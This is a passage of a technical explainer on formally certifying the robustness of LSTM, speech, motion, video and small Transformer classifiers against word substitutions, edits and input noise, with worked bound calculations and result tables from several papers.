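DeepPrism took about 23 seconds with single planes and between 223 and 294 seconds with the 16 rectangles. Mixing planes helps much more here than it did on the one-layer image networks. (Lin and colleagues also list results for RNN-Guard, but the first five percentages are identical to those in their table for one of the speech datasets. This looks like a copying error.)

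They argue that such perturbations make sense for text because GloVe, the method that produced the vectors, places words with similar meanings close together. But GloVe learns from which words occur near each other, so it can also place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, since they often occur in the same contexts. A ball of radius 0.05 may contain no other word, because that word's vector would have to be within 0.05 of the original in every coordinate. A much larger ball may contain words that should change the answer.

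### Lists of substitute words

Jia and colleagues build the perturbation set from actual words. For each word, they take up to eight nearest neighbours within a maximum distance, using a separate vector space that other researchers had adjusted to keep opposites far apart. When testing a network, they also reject substitutes that make the surrounding passage much less probable according to a language model.

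The attacker may replace any number of words at once, but each replacement must come from the list for the original word. This rules out chains in which the attacker replaces a substitute with one of its own substitutes, changing the meaning a little each time.

Even short texts have too many versions to check one by one. If a sentence has ten words with eight substitutes each, there are nine choices at every position, including the original word, and

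$$9^{10} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$$

possible sentences. Jia and colleagues used film reviews from the IMDB dataset, which can be hundreds of words long. The median review has $10^{31}$ versions and the largest number for any review is $10^{271}$.

One way around this would be to give every word the same vector as its substitutes, which would make the network robust automatically. However, Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of 50,000 words would then share a single vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This happens because if B is a substitute for A and C is a substitute for B, all three must have the same vector, even if C is not a substitute for A.

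### From word lists to intervals

Instead, Jia and colleagues enclose the vectors of each word and its substitutes in a box. For every coordinate, the box runs from the lowest value among these vectors to the highest. They then carry these intervals through the network, as in the earlier interval calculations.

A box can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the vectors $(0.2, 0.1)$, $(0.5, 0.4)$ and $(0.9, 0.8)$, and the network classifies a text as positive if $x_1 - x_2 > 0$. This difference is 0.1 for all three words. But the box allows any $x_1$ from 0.2 to 0.9 with any $x_2$ from 0.1 to 0.8, so the lowest difference it allows is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, and the proof fails.

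Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training an extra layer that transforms each word vector before they draw the box. In the example, the layer could output $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. The first output is then 0.1 for all three words and the second ranges from 0.3 to 1.7, so the new box is a line segment with no empty space, and the proof succeeds. This layer proved important in practice. Without it, or with the box drawn before it, a convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set, compared with 72.5% for their main version. (A convolutional network, or CNN, applies the same small filter to each group of neighbouring words.)

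To bound a gate product inside the LSTM, the verifier multiplies the ends of the two ranges in all four combinations and keeps the lowest and highest results. If a forget gate lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and the old cell state between −1 and 2, the products are −0.6, −0.9, 1.2 and 1.8, so the result lies between −0.9 and 1.8.

This takes only four multiplications per gate product, while POPQORN has to search for two planes, but the bounds are usually looser.

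Word lists would also work with POPQORN's linear bounds. Its backward pass ends with a row of coefficients $c_k$ for each word position $k$. Since the attacker chooses each word independently, the highest value of the linear bound over all permitted sentences is

$$\sum_{k} \max_{w \in S_k} c_k\,\phi(w) + \text{constant},$$

where $S_k$ is the list for position $k$, including the original word, and $\phi(w)$ is the vector of word $w$. For ten words with eight substitutes each, this requires 90 products of a row and a vector rather than 3.5 billion sentences. It needs no box around the words. In the example with three vectors, $c = (1, -1)$ gives exactly 0.1 for every word. The linear bounds on the LSTM's gates would still be approximate.

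### Training the network to be certifiable

Intervals are usually far too loose for an LSTM that somebody trained in the ordinary way. Jia and colleagues therefore include the interval bounds in training, as RNN-Guard later did with tighter bounds. Let $f$ be the ordinary loss on a text, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and $u$ an upper bound on the loss for any permitted version. Training minimises

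$$(1 - \kappa)\,f + \kappa\,u.$$

For the LSTM, $\kappa$ rises to 0.8, so the worst-case bound dominates by the end. Lowering $u$ can make the network more robust and can also make the intervals fit it more tightly.

Training is harder with full boxes from the start, so Jia and colleagues begin with each box shrunk to the original word's vector and expand it over 20 passes through the training data. Without this gradual expansion, the LSTM's certified accuracy on the development set fell from 62.5% to 43.7%.

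Jia and colleagues also had to keep the network from relying on words that have no listed substitutes. Words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary have none, so a network could gain certified accuracy by relying on them. Jia and colleagues therefore delete these words from the reviews before giving the reviews to the network. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no substitutes either, so a network can still rely on words that the attacker is not allowed to change.

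### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the network's answer is correct and the verifier proves that it stays correct for every permitted version. Jia and colleagues also ran a genetic attack, which keeps a population of 60 altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them over 40 rounds. The share of texts that the network still classifies correctly after this attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. The results for 1,000 IMDB reviews, in per cent, were:

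| Training | LSTM, certified | LSTM, after attack | CNN, certified | CNN, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| Data augmentation | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| With interval bounds | 63.0 | 64.7 | 74.2 | 75.0 |

(Data augmentation adds four randomly altered versions of every text to the training data.)

Most of the difference in certified accuracy between the two LSTMs comes from training rather than the verifier. For the LSTM trained with interval bounds, the true robust accuracy lies between 63.0% and 64.7%, so a better verifier could add at most 1.7 percentage points. For the LSTM with standard training, no verifier could certify more than 6.9% of examples, because the attack succeeds on the rest.

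A classifier that labels every IMDB review positive would have a certified accuracy of about 50%, though, because half of the reviews are positive. The LSTM's 63.0% was also lower than the 68.9% certified accuracy of a bag-of-words network, which averages the word vectors and ignores their order. Jia and colleagues suggest that interval errors grow along the LSTM's long chain of updates.

A separate experiment tested whether training with interval bounds prevents an LSTM from remembering anything over many steps. The network had to decide whether the first and last words of an artificial sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. An LSTM with 300 hidden units reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. This shows that certifiable memory is possible, but the training sequences had only three to ten words, so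 it doesn't show that the memory lasts over a whole review.

Making a network robust to word substitution somewhat lowers its ordinary accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered texts. The CNN's ordinary accuracy on IMDB fell from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues also tested networks on SNLI, a dataset in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A bag-of-words network's ordinary accuracy on SNLI fell from 83% to 79%, and its certified accuracy was 72.7%. They don't report the LSTM's ordinary accuracy. The CNN reached only 86% even on its training texts, so the problem was not overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

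Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in standard training, but certifying 1,000 reviews for the CNN took only 5 seconds. The genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

### Deleting and inserting words

A substitution leaves every other word in its place. If an attacker deletes a word, each later word reaches the network one step earlier. The box for a time step would then have to contain both the word that was originally there and the unrelated word after it.

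*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) introduced a small language for specifying such edits, including insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps. Its training method, A3T, could not handle recurrent networks because its bounds required the first layer to be linear apart from a constant, as in a convolutional network.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, extended certification of such edits to LSTMs and also trained networks that can be certified efficiently. Their method, ARC, stores the hidden states of edited texts that share a beginning (*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, 2022), so the network doesn't have to reread that beginning for every version.

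A three-word text shows how much this can save. Suppose an attacker may delete at most one word of "what great fun" and repeat at most one other word. This gives 13 versions:

- the original text
- three versions with a deletion, such as "what fun"
- three with a repetition, such as "what great great fun"
- six with both, such as "great fun fun".

Reading all 13 separately takes 39 recurrent updates. If the verifier stores the state after each shared beginning, it needs only 17.

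For longer texts, a verifier can save more computation by grouping states. Two states belong to the same group if the network has passed the same point in the original text and the attacker has used the same number of deletions and the same number of repetitions. The verifier encloses each group in a box and applies the next update to the whole box.

In this simplified example, the LSTM's hidden state is a single number $h$. It starts at 0, and each word changes it to $0.5h + s$, where $s$ is 0.2 for "what", 1 for "great" and 0.6 for "fun". The network classifies the text as positive if the final state is above 0.5.

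| Edits used so far | After "what" | After "great" | After "fun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.15 |
| One deletion | 0 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| One repetition | 0.3 | 1.15 to 1.55 | 1.175 to 1.375 |
| One of each | not possible | 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.75 to 1.55 |

The state after "great" ranges from 0.2 to 1. If the attacker deleted "what", the state was still 0, and reading "great" raises it to 1. If the attacker deletes "great", the state stays at 0.2. After the last word, the lowest possible state is 0.7, for the version "what fun", so the network classifies all 13 versions as positive.

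The reduction grows with the length of the text. With the same limits, a review of 200 different words has 40,201 versions but needs about 800 boxes. With up to two deletions and two repetitions, the same review has more than 388 million versions and needs about 1,800 boxes.

In this example, the boxes give the exact lowest and highest final states because the state is a single number that always increases with the previous state. An LSTM has many hidden units, so its boxes can also contain states that no edited text produces. The bounds may then be too loose to be useful unless the network is trained in a way that tightens them.

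### Do the permitted edits preserve the meaning?

A certificate is useful only if the answer should stay the same for every text in the perturbation set. Jia and colleagues based their lists on earlier work in which human judges found that altered texts kept their original label. However, their examples of successful attacks contain doubtful substitutions, including "unthinkable" for "incredible" and "unless" for "till". In another review, "creepy guy" became "terrifying buddy". Readers could probably still tell whether most of these reviews were positive, but often because of the words the attacker did not change.

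Lists that allow too many substitutions make robustness harder to achieve, and sometimes impossible. Suppose "decent" were on the lists for both "good" and "poor". Then "a good film" and "a poor film" could both become "a decent film". The network assigns that text only one label, so no verifier could certify both originals with their correct labels.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) describes a related problem in SAFER, a certified defence that randomly substitutes words. The substitutions connect many words whose meanings are unrelated, which makes it harder for the network to tell texts apart. SAFER gained some robustness, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

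Substitution lists also leave out many harmless edits. Jia and colleagues' lists do not cover paraphrases, typing errors or changes in word order, and robustness to substitutions doesn't necessarily extend to these edits. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of certification methods, describes an experiment in which networks trained with interval bounds were not robust to changes in syntax and meaning.

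The same review reports a proposal to test language models for "semantic robustness" instead, using sentence templates for phenomena such as simple negation and sarcasm. Such tests address a limit of any certificate that requires the answer to stay the same. A classifier should change its answer when "the film was good" becomes "the film was not good", but a certificate for word substitutions doesn't show whether it will.

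### Higher certified shares since 2019

The 2022 paper on causal intervention reports certified accuracies against word substitutions of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews. The IMDB result is 7.2 percentage points higher than that of the best other method tested. It is also higher than the 63.0% of Jia and colleagues' LSTM, but that comparison is less direct because the network and the certification method both differ. The paper also reports that interval bounds were too loose to certify anything on BERT, a much deeper Transformer network.

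For LSTMs, tighter bounds and realistic word lists have largely been developed separately. Lin and colleagues' 2025 experiment used much tighter bounds than intervals but perturbed vectors instead of words. The LSTM that Jia and colleagues trained with data augmentation would be a good test of combining them. Intervals certified none of its predictions, but 33.0% remained correct after the attack, so tighter bounds could certify up to a third of the reviews without changing the network.

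## What do the certificates guarantee about speech, motion and video?

A small change to a digital recording always gives another recording, whereas a small change to a word's vector may not correspond to any text. A recording consists of samples, thousands of numbers per second that trace the sound wave. Ryou and colleagues let every sample change by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and prove that the network still recognises the same word.

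The speech networks choose one word from a list of 10 or 35 for each short clip, rather than transcribing sentences. Software first converts the recording into a few loudness values per frame, so the verifier has to track the perturbation through this conversion before it reaches the LSTM.

### From sound wave to features

The conversion has four stages:

1. The software cuts the recording into frames. It subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, which balances strong low frequencies against weak high ones, and fades each frame out at its edges (windowing). A Fourier transform then splits the frame into frequencies, with a real and an imaginary part for each. All these steps are weighted sums of samples, so one matrix can perform them: $Y = SM_1$.
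2. It squares every entry: $\Theta = Y \odot Y$.
3. It adds the two squares for each frequency to get the power, then combines neighbouring frequencies with triangular Mel filters, whose spacing imitates human hearing. This is again one matrix: $\tilde{X} = \Theta M_2$.
4. It takes the logarithm of every entry: $X = \log \tilde{X}$.

The matrix stages are linear, so the verifier handles them exactly. Only the square and the logarithm need bounding lines.

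In the spoken-digit experiments, each frame has 256 samples (32 milliseconds) and yields ten features. Each frame starts 200 samples after the previous one, so neighbouring frames share 56 samples. Backsubstitution traces both frames back to these shared samples, which preserves the dependence between the frames.

### Bounding the square and the logarithm

The square curve bends upwards, so over a range from $l$ to $u$ it lies below its chord and above its tangents. Ryou and colleagues normally use the tangent at the midpoint:

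$$(u+l)\,x - \left(\frac{u+l}{2}\right)^2 \;\le\; x^2 \;\le\; (u+l)\,x - ul.$$

For $x$ between 1 and 5, the lower line is $6x - 9$, which falls to −3 at $x = 1$. This bound on the square is valid, but the next nonlinear stage can't use it because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The verifier then uses a different tangent that is slightly positive ($10^{-5}$) at the end of the range nearest zero. In this example, that tangent is approximately $4x - 4$. If the range includes zero, the lower line is 0.

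The logarithm bends downwards, so the chord is now the lower line and the tangent at the midpoint the upper one:

$$\log l + \frac{\log u - \log l}{u - l}\,(x - l) \;\le\; \log x \;\le\; \frac{2x}{u+l} - 1 + \log\frac{u+l}{2}.$$

(The paper's text describes the upper line as parallel to the chord, but a parallel line through that point would cross the curve. The printed formula gives the tangent, which is valid.)

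Suppose an attacker changes only the volume of a sound. One frequency component $y$ varies between 0.9 and 1.1, and another is always half as large. The logarithms of their squares always differ by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Intervals treat the two components as unrelated, so they allow this difference to be up to 0.40 larger or smaller. The linear bounds limit the error to 0.035, which gives a much more precise description of the input for a network that compares the two frequencies.

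The logarithm also makes quiet passages sensitive to noise. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the same for every sample, and Ryou and colleagues set it relative to the loudest sample in the recording. If a quiet frame peaks at 0.1% of that level, noise at 0.03% of the same level is almost a third as strong as the frame's peak and can change its features considerably.

### Spoken digits and commands

Ryou and colleagues trained a network with two LSTM layers of 32 units on the Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD), which contains digits from six speakers. The network reads 14.7 frames on average and classifies 83.6% of recordings correctly. They measured the perturbation in decibels (dB), where −80 dB is 0.01% of the recording's peak. Their verifier, Prover, certified 86% of the tested recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB using a single plane for each gate bound. When they replaced the linear bounds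 on the square and logarithm with intervals, these shares fell to 61% and 20%.

At −70 dB, learned mixes of planes certified twice as many recordings as single planes. All these percentages refer to the first 100 recordings that the network classified correctly. If those recordings are typical, the 86% corresponds to about 72% of all recordings.

Google Speech Commands (GSC) has 35 words. A network with two LSTM layers of 50 units classified 80% of the recordings correctly. With mixed planes, Prover certified 75% at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Ryou and colleagues point out that the verifier must rule out 34 wrong words instead of nine wrong digits. However, the GSC network has more units and uses longer frames, so the number of words may not explain the whole difference.

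Lin and colleagues later tested DeepPrism on both datasets. The table shows the percentage of recordings certified.

| Dataset | Perturbation | Prover, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes | DeepPrism, planes from 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDD | −90 dB | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| FSDD | −85 dB | 81 | 84 | 89 |
| FSDD | −80 dB | 70 | 72 | 85 |
| GSC | −100 dB | 44 | 46 | 67 |
| GSC | −95 dB | 28 | 29 | 52 |
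| GSC | −90 dB | 14 | 14 | 30 |
| GSC | −80 dB | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With single planes, DeepPrism is barely better than Prover, although it certified far more images. Preprocessing errors might hide some of the benefit, but they cannot be the only limit, because extra planes for the gates raise the GSC result at −100 dB from 46% to 67%. They also increase the time per GSC recording from about 15 seconds to between 458 and 682 seconds. More planes do not always help, since at −90 dB on GSC, two rectangles gave 35% and sixteen gave 30%.

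### How loud is the certified noise?

Ryou and colleagues compare the largest change $\delta_i$ to any sample with the largest sample $s_i$ of the original recording:

$$\mathrm{dB}_s(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|s_i|}.$$

Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used the same measure for attacks on DeepSpeech, an LSTM-based speech-transcription system. Their recordings store each sample as a whole number between about −32,768 and 32,768, so the table also gives each level in steps on that scale, assuming a recording that uses the full range.

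| Level | Share of peak | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −31 dB | 2.8% | 923 | Average attack on DeepSpeech |
| −45 dB | 0.56% | 184 | Quiet end of the 95% interval for these attacks |
| −70 dB | 0.03% | 10 | Loudest noise in the FSDD tests |
| −90 dB | 0.003% | 1 | 86% of FSDD recordings certified with single planes |
| −100 dB | 0.001% | 0.3 | 46% of GSC recordings certified with mixed planes |
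| −110 dB | 0.0003% | 0.1 | 75% of GSC recordings certified with mixed planes |

Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The average attack has about 90 times the amplitude of the loudest noise in the FSDD tests, and about 2,800 times that of the noise at −100 dB. At −100 dB, an attacker who must supply a file in this whole-number format could not change any sample, so a certificate would cover only the original recording.

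The attack sizes are not upper bounds on the certified networks' robustness, though. Carlini and Wagner had to make DeepSpeech output a sentence of their choice, while a word classifier fails if it outputs any wrong word, which might take a smaller perturbation. Neither Ryou and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report attacks on their speech networks, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from loose bounds.

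Ordinary background noise is also much less harmful than noise designed to cause errors. In a test from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), a designed perturbation succeeded on 65% of recordings, while random noise with the same maximum amplitude succeeded far less often. A network without a certificate at −60 dB may therefore still work well in a noisy room.

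Amplitude is an imperfect measure of what people hear. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that listeners can easily notice earlier attacks. They hid their perturbations through auditory masking, in which one sound makes another inaudible, and confirmed the effect in a study with listeners. An attack could therefore exceed the certified amplitude limit and still be inaudible.

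A word classifier should give the same answer even when noise is audible, as long as people still understand the word. The listening study in *SirenAttack* (2019) used attacks on a convolutional network for spoken commands. Participants recognised 93.5% of the original clips and 92% of the attacked ones, and never heard the word that the attacker wanted the network to output.

The certificates also don't cover harmless changes in timing. At 8,000 samples per second, shifting a 200 Hz tone by one sample, or an eighth of a millisecond, changes sample values by up to 16% of the tone's peak (−16 dB). Nobody would hear this shift, but it lies far outside every certified region in the table.

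### Why transcription is harder to certify

DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 frames. For each frame, it estimates the probability of 28 symbols: the letters, a space and a special blank. A decoder then merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb".

If the decoder takes the most probable symbol in each frame, one could certify a transcript by proving that none of these symbols changes. For a three-second recording, this requires $150 \cdot 27 = 4{,}050$ comparisons, whereas a GSC clip needs 34. This test is stricter than necessary, because different symbol sequences can produce the same text. Some changes to the text also do little harm, such as Carlini and Wagner's example of "sentense" for "sentence".

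### Perturbing features instead of sound

Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, leave preprocessing out of the verification and perturb the extracted features. One of their LSTMs reads 12 coefficients per time step from recordings of Japanese vowels. They report that 74.86% of the recordings are robust if every coefficient may change by up to 50% of the mean value, and 8.38% if the limit is 90%. We can infer little from these limits about noise in the original sound, because the paper does not calculate which sounds would produce such features.

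The proof also uses an incorrect formula. Pal and Johnson extend star sets to LSTMs by stating, without proof, that the entry-by-entry product of two star sets is another star set. Their formula multiplies the two centres and keeps the original vectors. As printed, the matrix of vectors also has the wrong number of rows. If two numbers each lie between 1 and 3, their product can be anything from 1 to 9. The formula gives a centre of 4 and adds the two original variations of 1, so its range is only 2 to 6. A verifier that used this formula could therefore miss states that the LSTM can reach.

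One result is also suspicious. At the 50% level, 68.21% of the vowel recordings are reported as robust to changes in one coefficient, but 74.86% are reported as robust to changes in all twelve. If the limit per coefficient is the same, an exact method could not give a higher percentage for all twelve, because any recording robust to changes in all twelve is also robust to changes in just one. Unless the published code computes the products differently, these percentages should not count as certificates.

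### Motion sensors

Ryou and colleagues also certified a network that recognises six human activities from recorded accelerations and rotation speeds. Unlike a control agent, the network does not influence what happens next. It reads up to six seconds of data in half-second windows and reaches 88% accuracy.

The motion network has four LSTM layers of 256 units, making it much larger than the speech networks. A full six-second recording fills at least 12 windows, which gives about 37,000 gate products. Mixed planes certified more recordings than single planes at every perturbation size tested. Verification was still faster than for speech, which Ryou and colleagues attribute to having only five wrong answers to rule out. They do not compare the perturbations with the measurement errors of real sensors, so the practical value of these certificates is unclear.

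### Video

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) studies a network in which VGG16, a convolutional network, extracts features from one frame per second and an LSTM processes them in order. The videos come from UCF101, a dataset of clips showing 101 human actions, such as hammer throwing and floor gymnastics.

Wu and Kwiatkowska perturb the optical flow, which describes how each pixel appears to move between two neighbouring frames. They apply the altered flow to the original frames to obtain a new video, and measure the change as a distance between flows. They observe that brightening a frame hardly affects its flow, so two videos can look different and still have nearly the same flow. The flow certificate therefore covers altered motion, and they calculate a separate bound for brightness.

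They find a lower bound on the smallest harmful change in three steps:

1. They use a Lipschitz constant for each class, which limits how quickly its score can change. As in the CLEVER-RNN score, dividing the true class's lead by such limits gives a distance within which a rival cannot overtake it. Here the divisor is the sum of the two classes' constants.
2. They place a grid over the possible flows, fine enough that the class cannot change between a grid point and its immediate surroundings. Only a finite number of points then need checking.
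3. A search algorithm called A* explores the grid outwards from the original flow. It never overestimates the distance to a harmful grid point, so its smallest remaining estimate is a lower bound on that distance. To cover the flows between grid points, their theorem subtracts half the diagonal of a grid cell.

This approach needs no bounding planes for the LSTM, but it needs valid Lipschitz constants, and the paper does not explain how to obtain them for this network. The choice of grid also depends on how distances between videos translate into distances between flows, which the paper does not specify.

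For a hammer-throwing clip, the lower bound reached 52.95 after 1,000 search steps, while an attack succeeded at a distance of 5,670.31, about 107 times as far. For a gymnastics clip, the lower bound was 146.61 and an attack succeeded at 2,100.45, about 14 times as far. Wu and Kwiatkowska call all changes below the lower bounds safe. However, these are bounds for the grid, and the paper does not give the grid spacing needed for the subtraction.

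More search could raise the lower bounds further, but each step takes minutes, and an update can take hours once the search tree is large. Wu and Kwiatkowska report bounds only for individual clips, so the share of UCF101 videos that the method could certify at a useful distance is unknown.

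## Why did these methods not extend to Transformers?

The main obstacle was cost. A Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has no recurrent update. Every position in a sequence reads every other position directly, and this takes far more products of varying quantities than an LSTM needs. Linear bounds can handle such products, but the methods of 2019 computed them too slowly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, found a faster way and certified Transformers with up to three layers. (Shi was later also the first author of the GenBaB paper.)

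The operation that links the positions is self-attention. From the vector at each position $j$, the network computes a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, each by multiplying with a learned matrix. With $d$ for the number of entries in a query, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

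The formula for $w_{ij}$, called softmax, turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to 1. If a word has scores of 2 and 0 for the two words of a text, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and then passes the result at each position through a small feed-forward network.

### What the 2019 methods lacked

For a fixed sequence length, a Transformer is already a feed-forward network, so there is nothing to unroll. Akintunde et al.'s method fails at the next step, which encodes the network as linear constraints, because attention scores multiply two quantities that both depend on the input and softmax contains exponentials. Researchers have also studied Transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, but the products remain, so the solver needs quadratic constraints. *Precise Verification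 of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes this approach as exact but less scalable.

POPQORN could in principle bound the products in a Transformer, but it runs gradient descent for every bounding plane, and a Transformer has many more of these products than an LSTM. An LSTM with 32 hidden units and 14 frames has 1,344 gate products. For a 32-word input, a single layer of the Transformers that Shi and colleagues certified has more than half a million products. Each of the $32 \cdot 32 = 1{,}024$ pairs of positions requires 256 products of queries and keys, counted over all heads, and another 256 products of attention weights and values.

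Backsubstitution also takes more computation in a Transformer. In a recurrent network, each backward step leads to one earlier hidden state and one frame. In a Transformer, the bound for one position depends on all positions in the layer below, so the verifier must keep a matrix of coefficients for every pair of positions. For $n$ positions and $m$ sub-layers (the separate operations that make up the layers), the number of matrices grows in proportion to $m^2n^2$.

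### A plane without a search

Shi and colleagues replace gradient descent with a formula. Let $x$ lie between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ can be negative, so

$$(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad xy \;\ge\; l_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x l_y.$$

The right-hand side is a lower plane. Starting from $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$ gives an upper plane in the same way:

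$$xy \;\le\; u_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x u_y.$$

The gap between the product and the lower plane is $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$. It is zero along two edges of the rectangle and largest at the opposite corner, where it equals the product of the two range widths. The average gap is a quarter of this maximum. If both variables lie between −1 and 1, the lower plane is $-x - y - 1$. At the corner $(1, 1)$, the plane equals −3 and the product equals 1, so the gap is $2 \cdot 2 = 4$.

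Shi and colleagues prove that no valid plane has a smaller average gap than theirs. Their proof uses the fact that the surface $xy$ is straight along every edge of the rectangle and has no peak or valley inside it. A plane that is valid at the four corners is therefore valid on the whole rectangle, which is not always true for the LSTM product $\sigma(v)\,z$.

The formula could have saved POPQORN its search on LSTMs too. Treat $\sigma(v)$ as a single quantity $s$, bound $sz$ with the formula, and then replace $s$ by a line in $v$. For $v$ and $z$ between −1 and 1, the upper plane is $s + 0.269z - 0.269$. Inserting the line $\sigma(v) \le 0.231v + 0.507$ gives

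$$\sigma(v)\,z \;\le\; 0.231v + 0.269z + 0.238.$$

Prover's sampling and correction produced this same plane in the earlier gate example. On other ranges, two separate relaxations may be looser than one plane fitted to the whole product, but they need no search.

### How the gaps add up in a score

Each score is a sum of many products, so the gaps in their bounds add up. Suppose that queries and keys have 64 entries, each varying over a range of width 0.2. The lower plane for each product can then be up to $0.2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.04$ too low, and the sum up to $64 \cdot 0.04 = 2.56$ too low. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ reduces this gap to 0.32, which is enough to change an exponential by a factor of 1.38. Doubling the width of the ranges makes the gap four times as large.

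Separate planes also miss cancellations between products. Let the query be $(x, x)$ and the key $(y, -y)$, with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1. The score is always $xy - xy = 0$. But the first product is −1 at the opposite corners $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so a valid lower plane can't be higher than −1 at the centre. The same limit applies to the second product. The best lower bound that any choice of planes can prove for the score is therefore −2, and the planes from the formula prove only −4.

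### From scores to weights

For softmax, the verifier bounds each exponential with a chord above and a tangent below. It adds these lines to bound the sum, encloses the reciprocal of the sum between two more lines, and then uses the product planes to bound each exponential times that reciprocal.

The linear lower bound on an exponential has to stay positive, because otherwise the lower bound on the sum could reach zero and the sum's reciprocal would have no upper bound. For a score $s$ between 0 and 4, the tangent at the midpoint is $e^2(s - 1)$, which falls to −7.4 at $s = 0$. Shi and colleagues instead use the tangent at $s = 0.99$, which is still about 0.03 at $s = 0$.

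They also explain that they don't bound the quotient $x/y$ directly because a plane can come closest to this surface inside the rectangle, so checking the corners would not be enough.

### Forwards through attention, backwards elsewhere

To reduce the number of matrices, Shi and colleagues propagate bounds forward through attention. For every unit, they store a lower and an upper bound as linear functions of the words that may change. If only one of 32 words may change, these functions need coefficients for only that word, so the saving is greatest for attacks on few words.

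Forward bounds are looser because the verifier computes them before accounting for how later layers use them. Suppose two units both copy a hidden value $h$, and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other. A backward pass adds the weights 1 and −1, which cancel, so $h$ has no effect on the result. A forward pass bounds each copy separately, so its upper bound on the difference is the full gap between the upper and lower bounds of $h$.

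The combined method uses backward passes for the feed-forward parts. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, the verifier inserts the stored forward bounds and goes directly to the input. The number of matrices then grows as $m^2n$ instead of $m^2n^2$. Shi and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for a fully backward method. The table shows the average $\ell_2$ radius for changes to one word, on Yelp business reviews and film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

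| Direction | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The combined method gives almost the same radii as the backward one in a fifth of the time or less.

### The first certified Transformers

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained Transformers with one to three layers and four attention heads to classify these texts as positive or negative. Attention used vectors of 256 numbers, and the feed-forward layers had 512 hidden units. The results below are averages over the word positions in ten correctly classified test texts of at most 32 words. They found an upper bound on the true radius by searching the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the classification.

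| Dataset | Layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest harmful word | Linear bounds ÷ nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

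Intervals are useless here, and each additional layer shrinks the radius they certify at least several hundredfold. Linear bounds do much better, but on Yelp their certified radius also falls by a factor of 6.7 when the network goes from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest harmful word barely changes. The true radius could be well below that distance, because the search for harmful words tried only vectors that belong to actual words.

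Part of the drop comes from the products in the attention scores. If one word changes, only its query, key and value vary in the first layer. A product with one fixed factor is linear, so the planes that bound it have no gap between them. Of the 1,024 scores for a 32-word text, only the score of the changed word with itself multiplies two varying vectors. After the first attention layer, every position can depend on the changed word, so all later scores have gaps.

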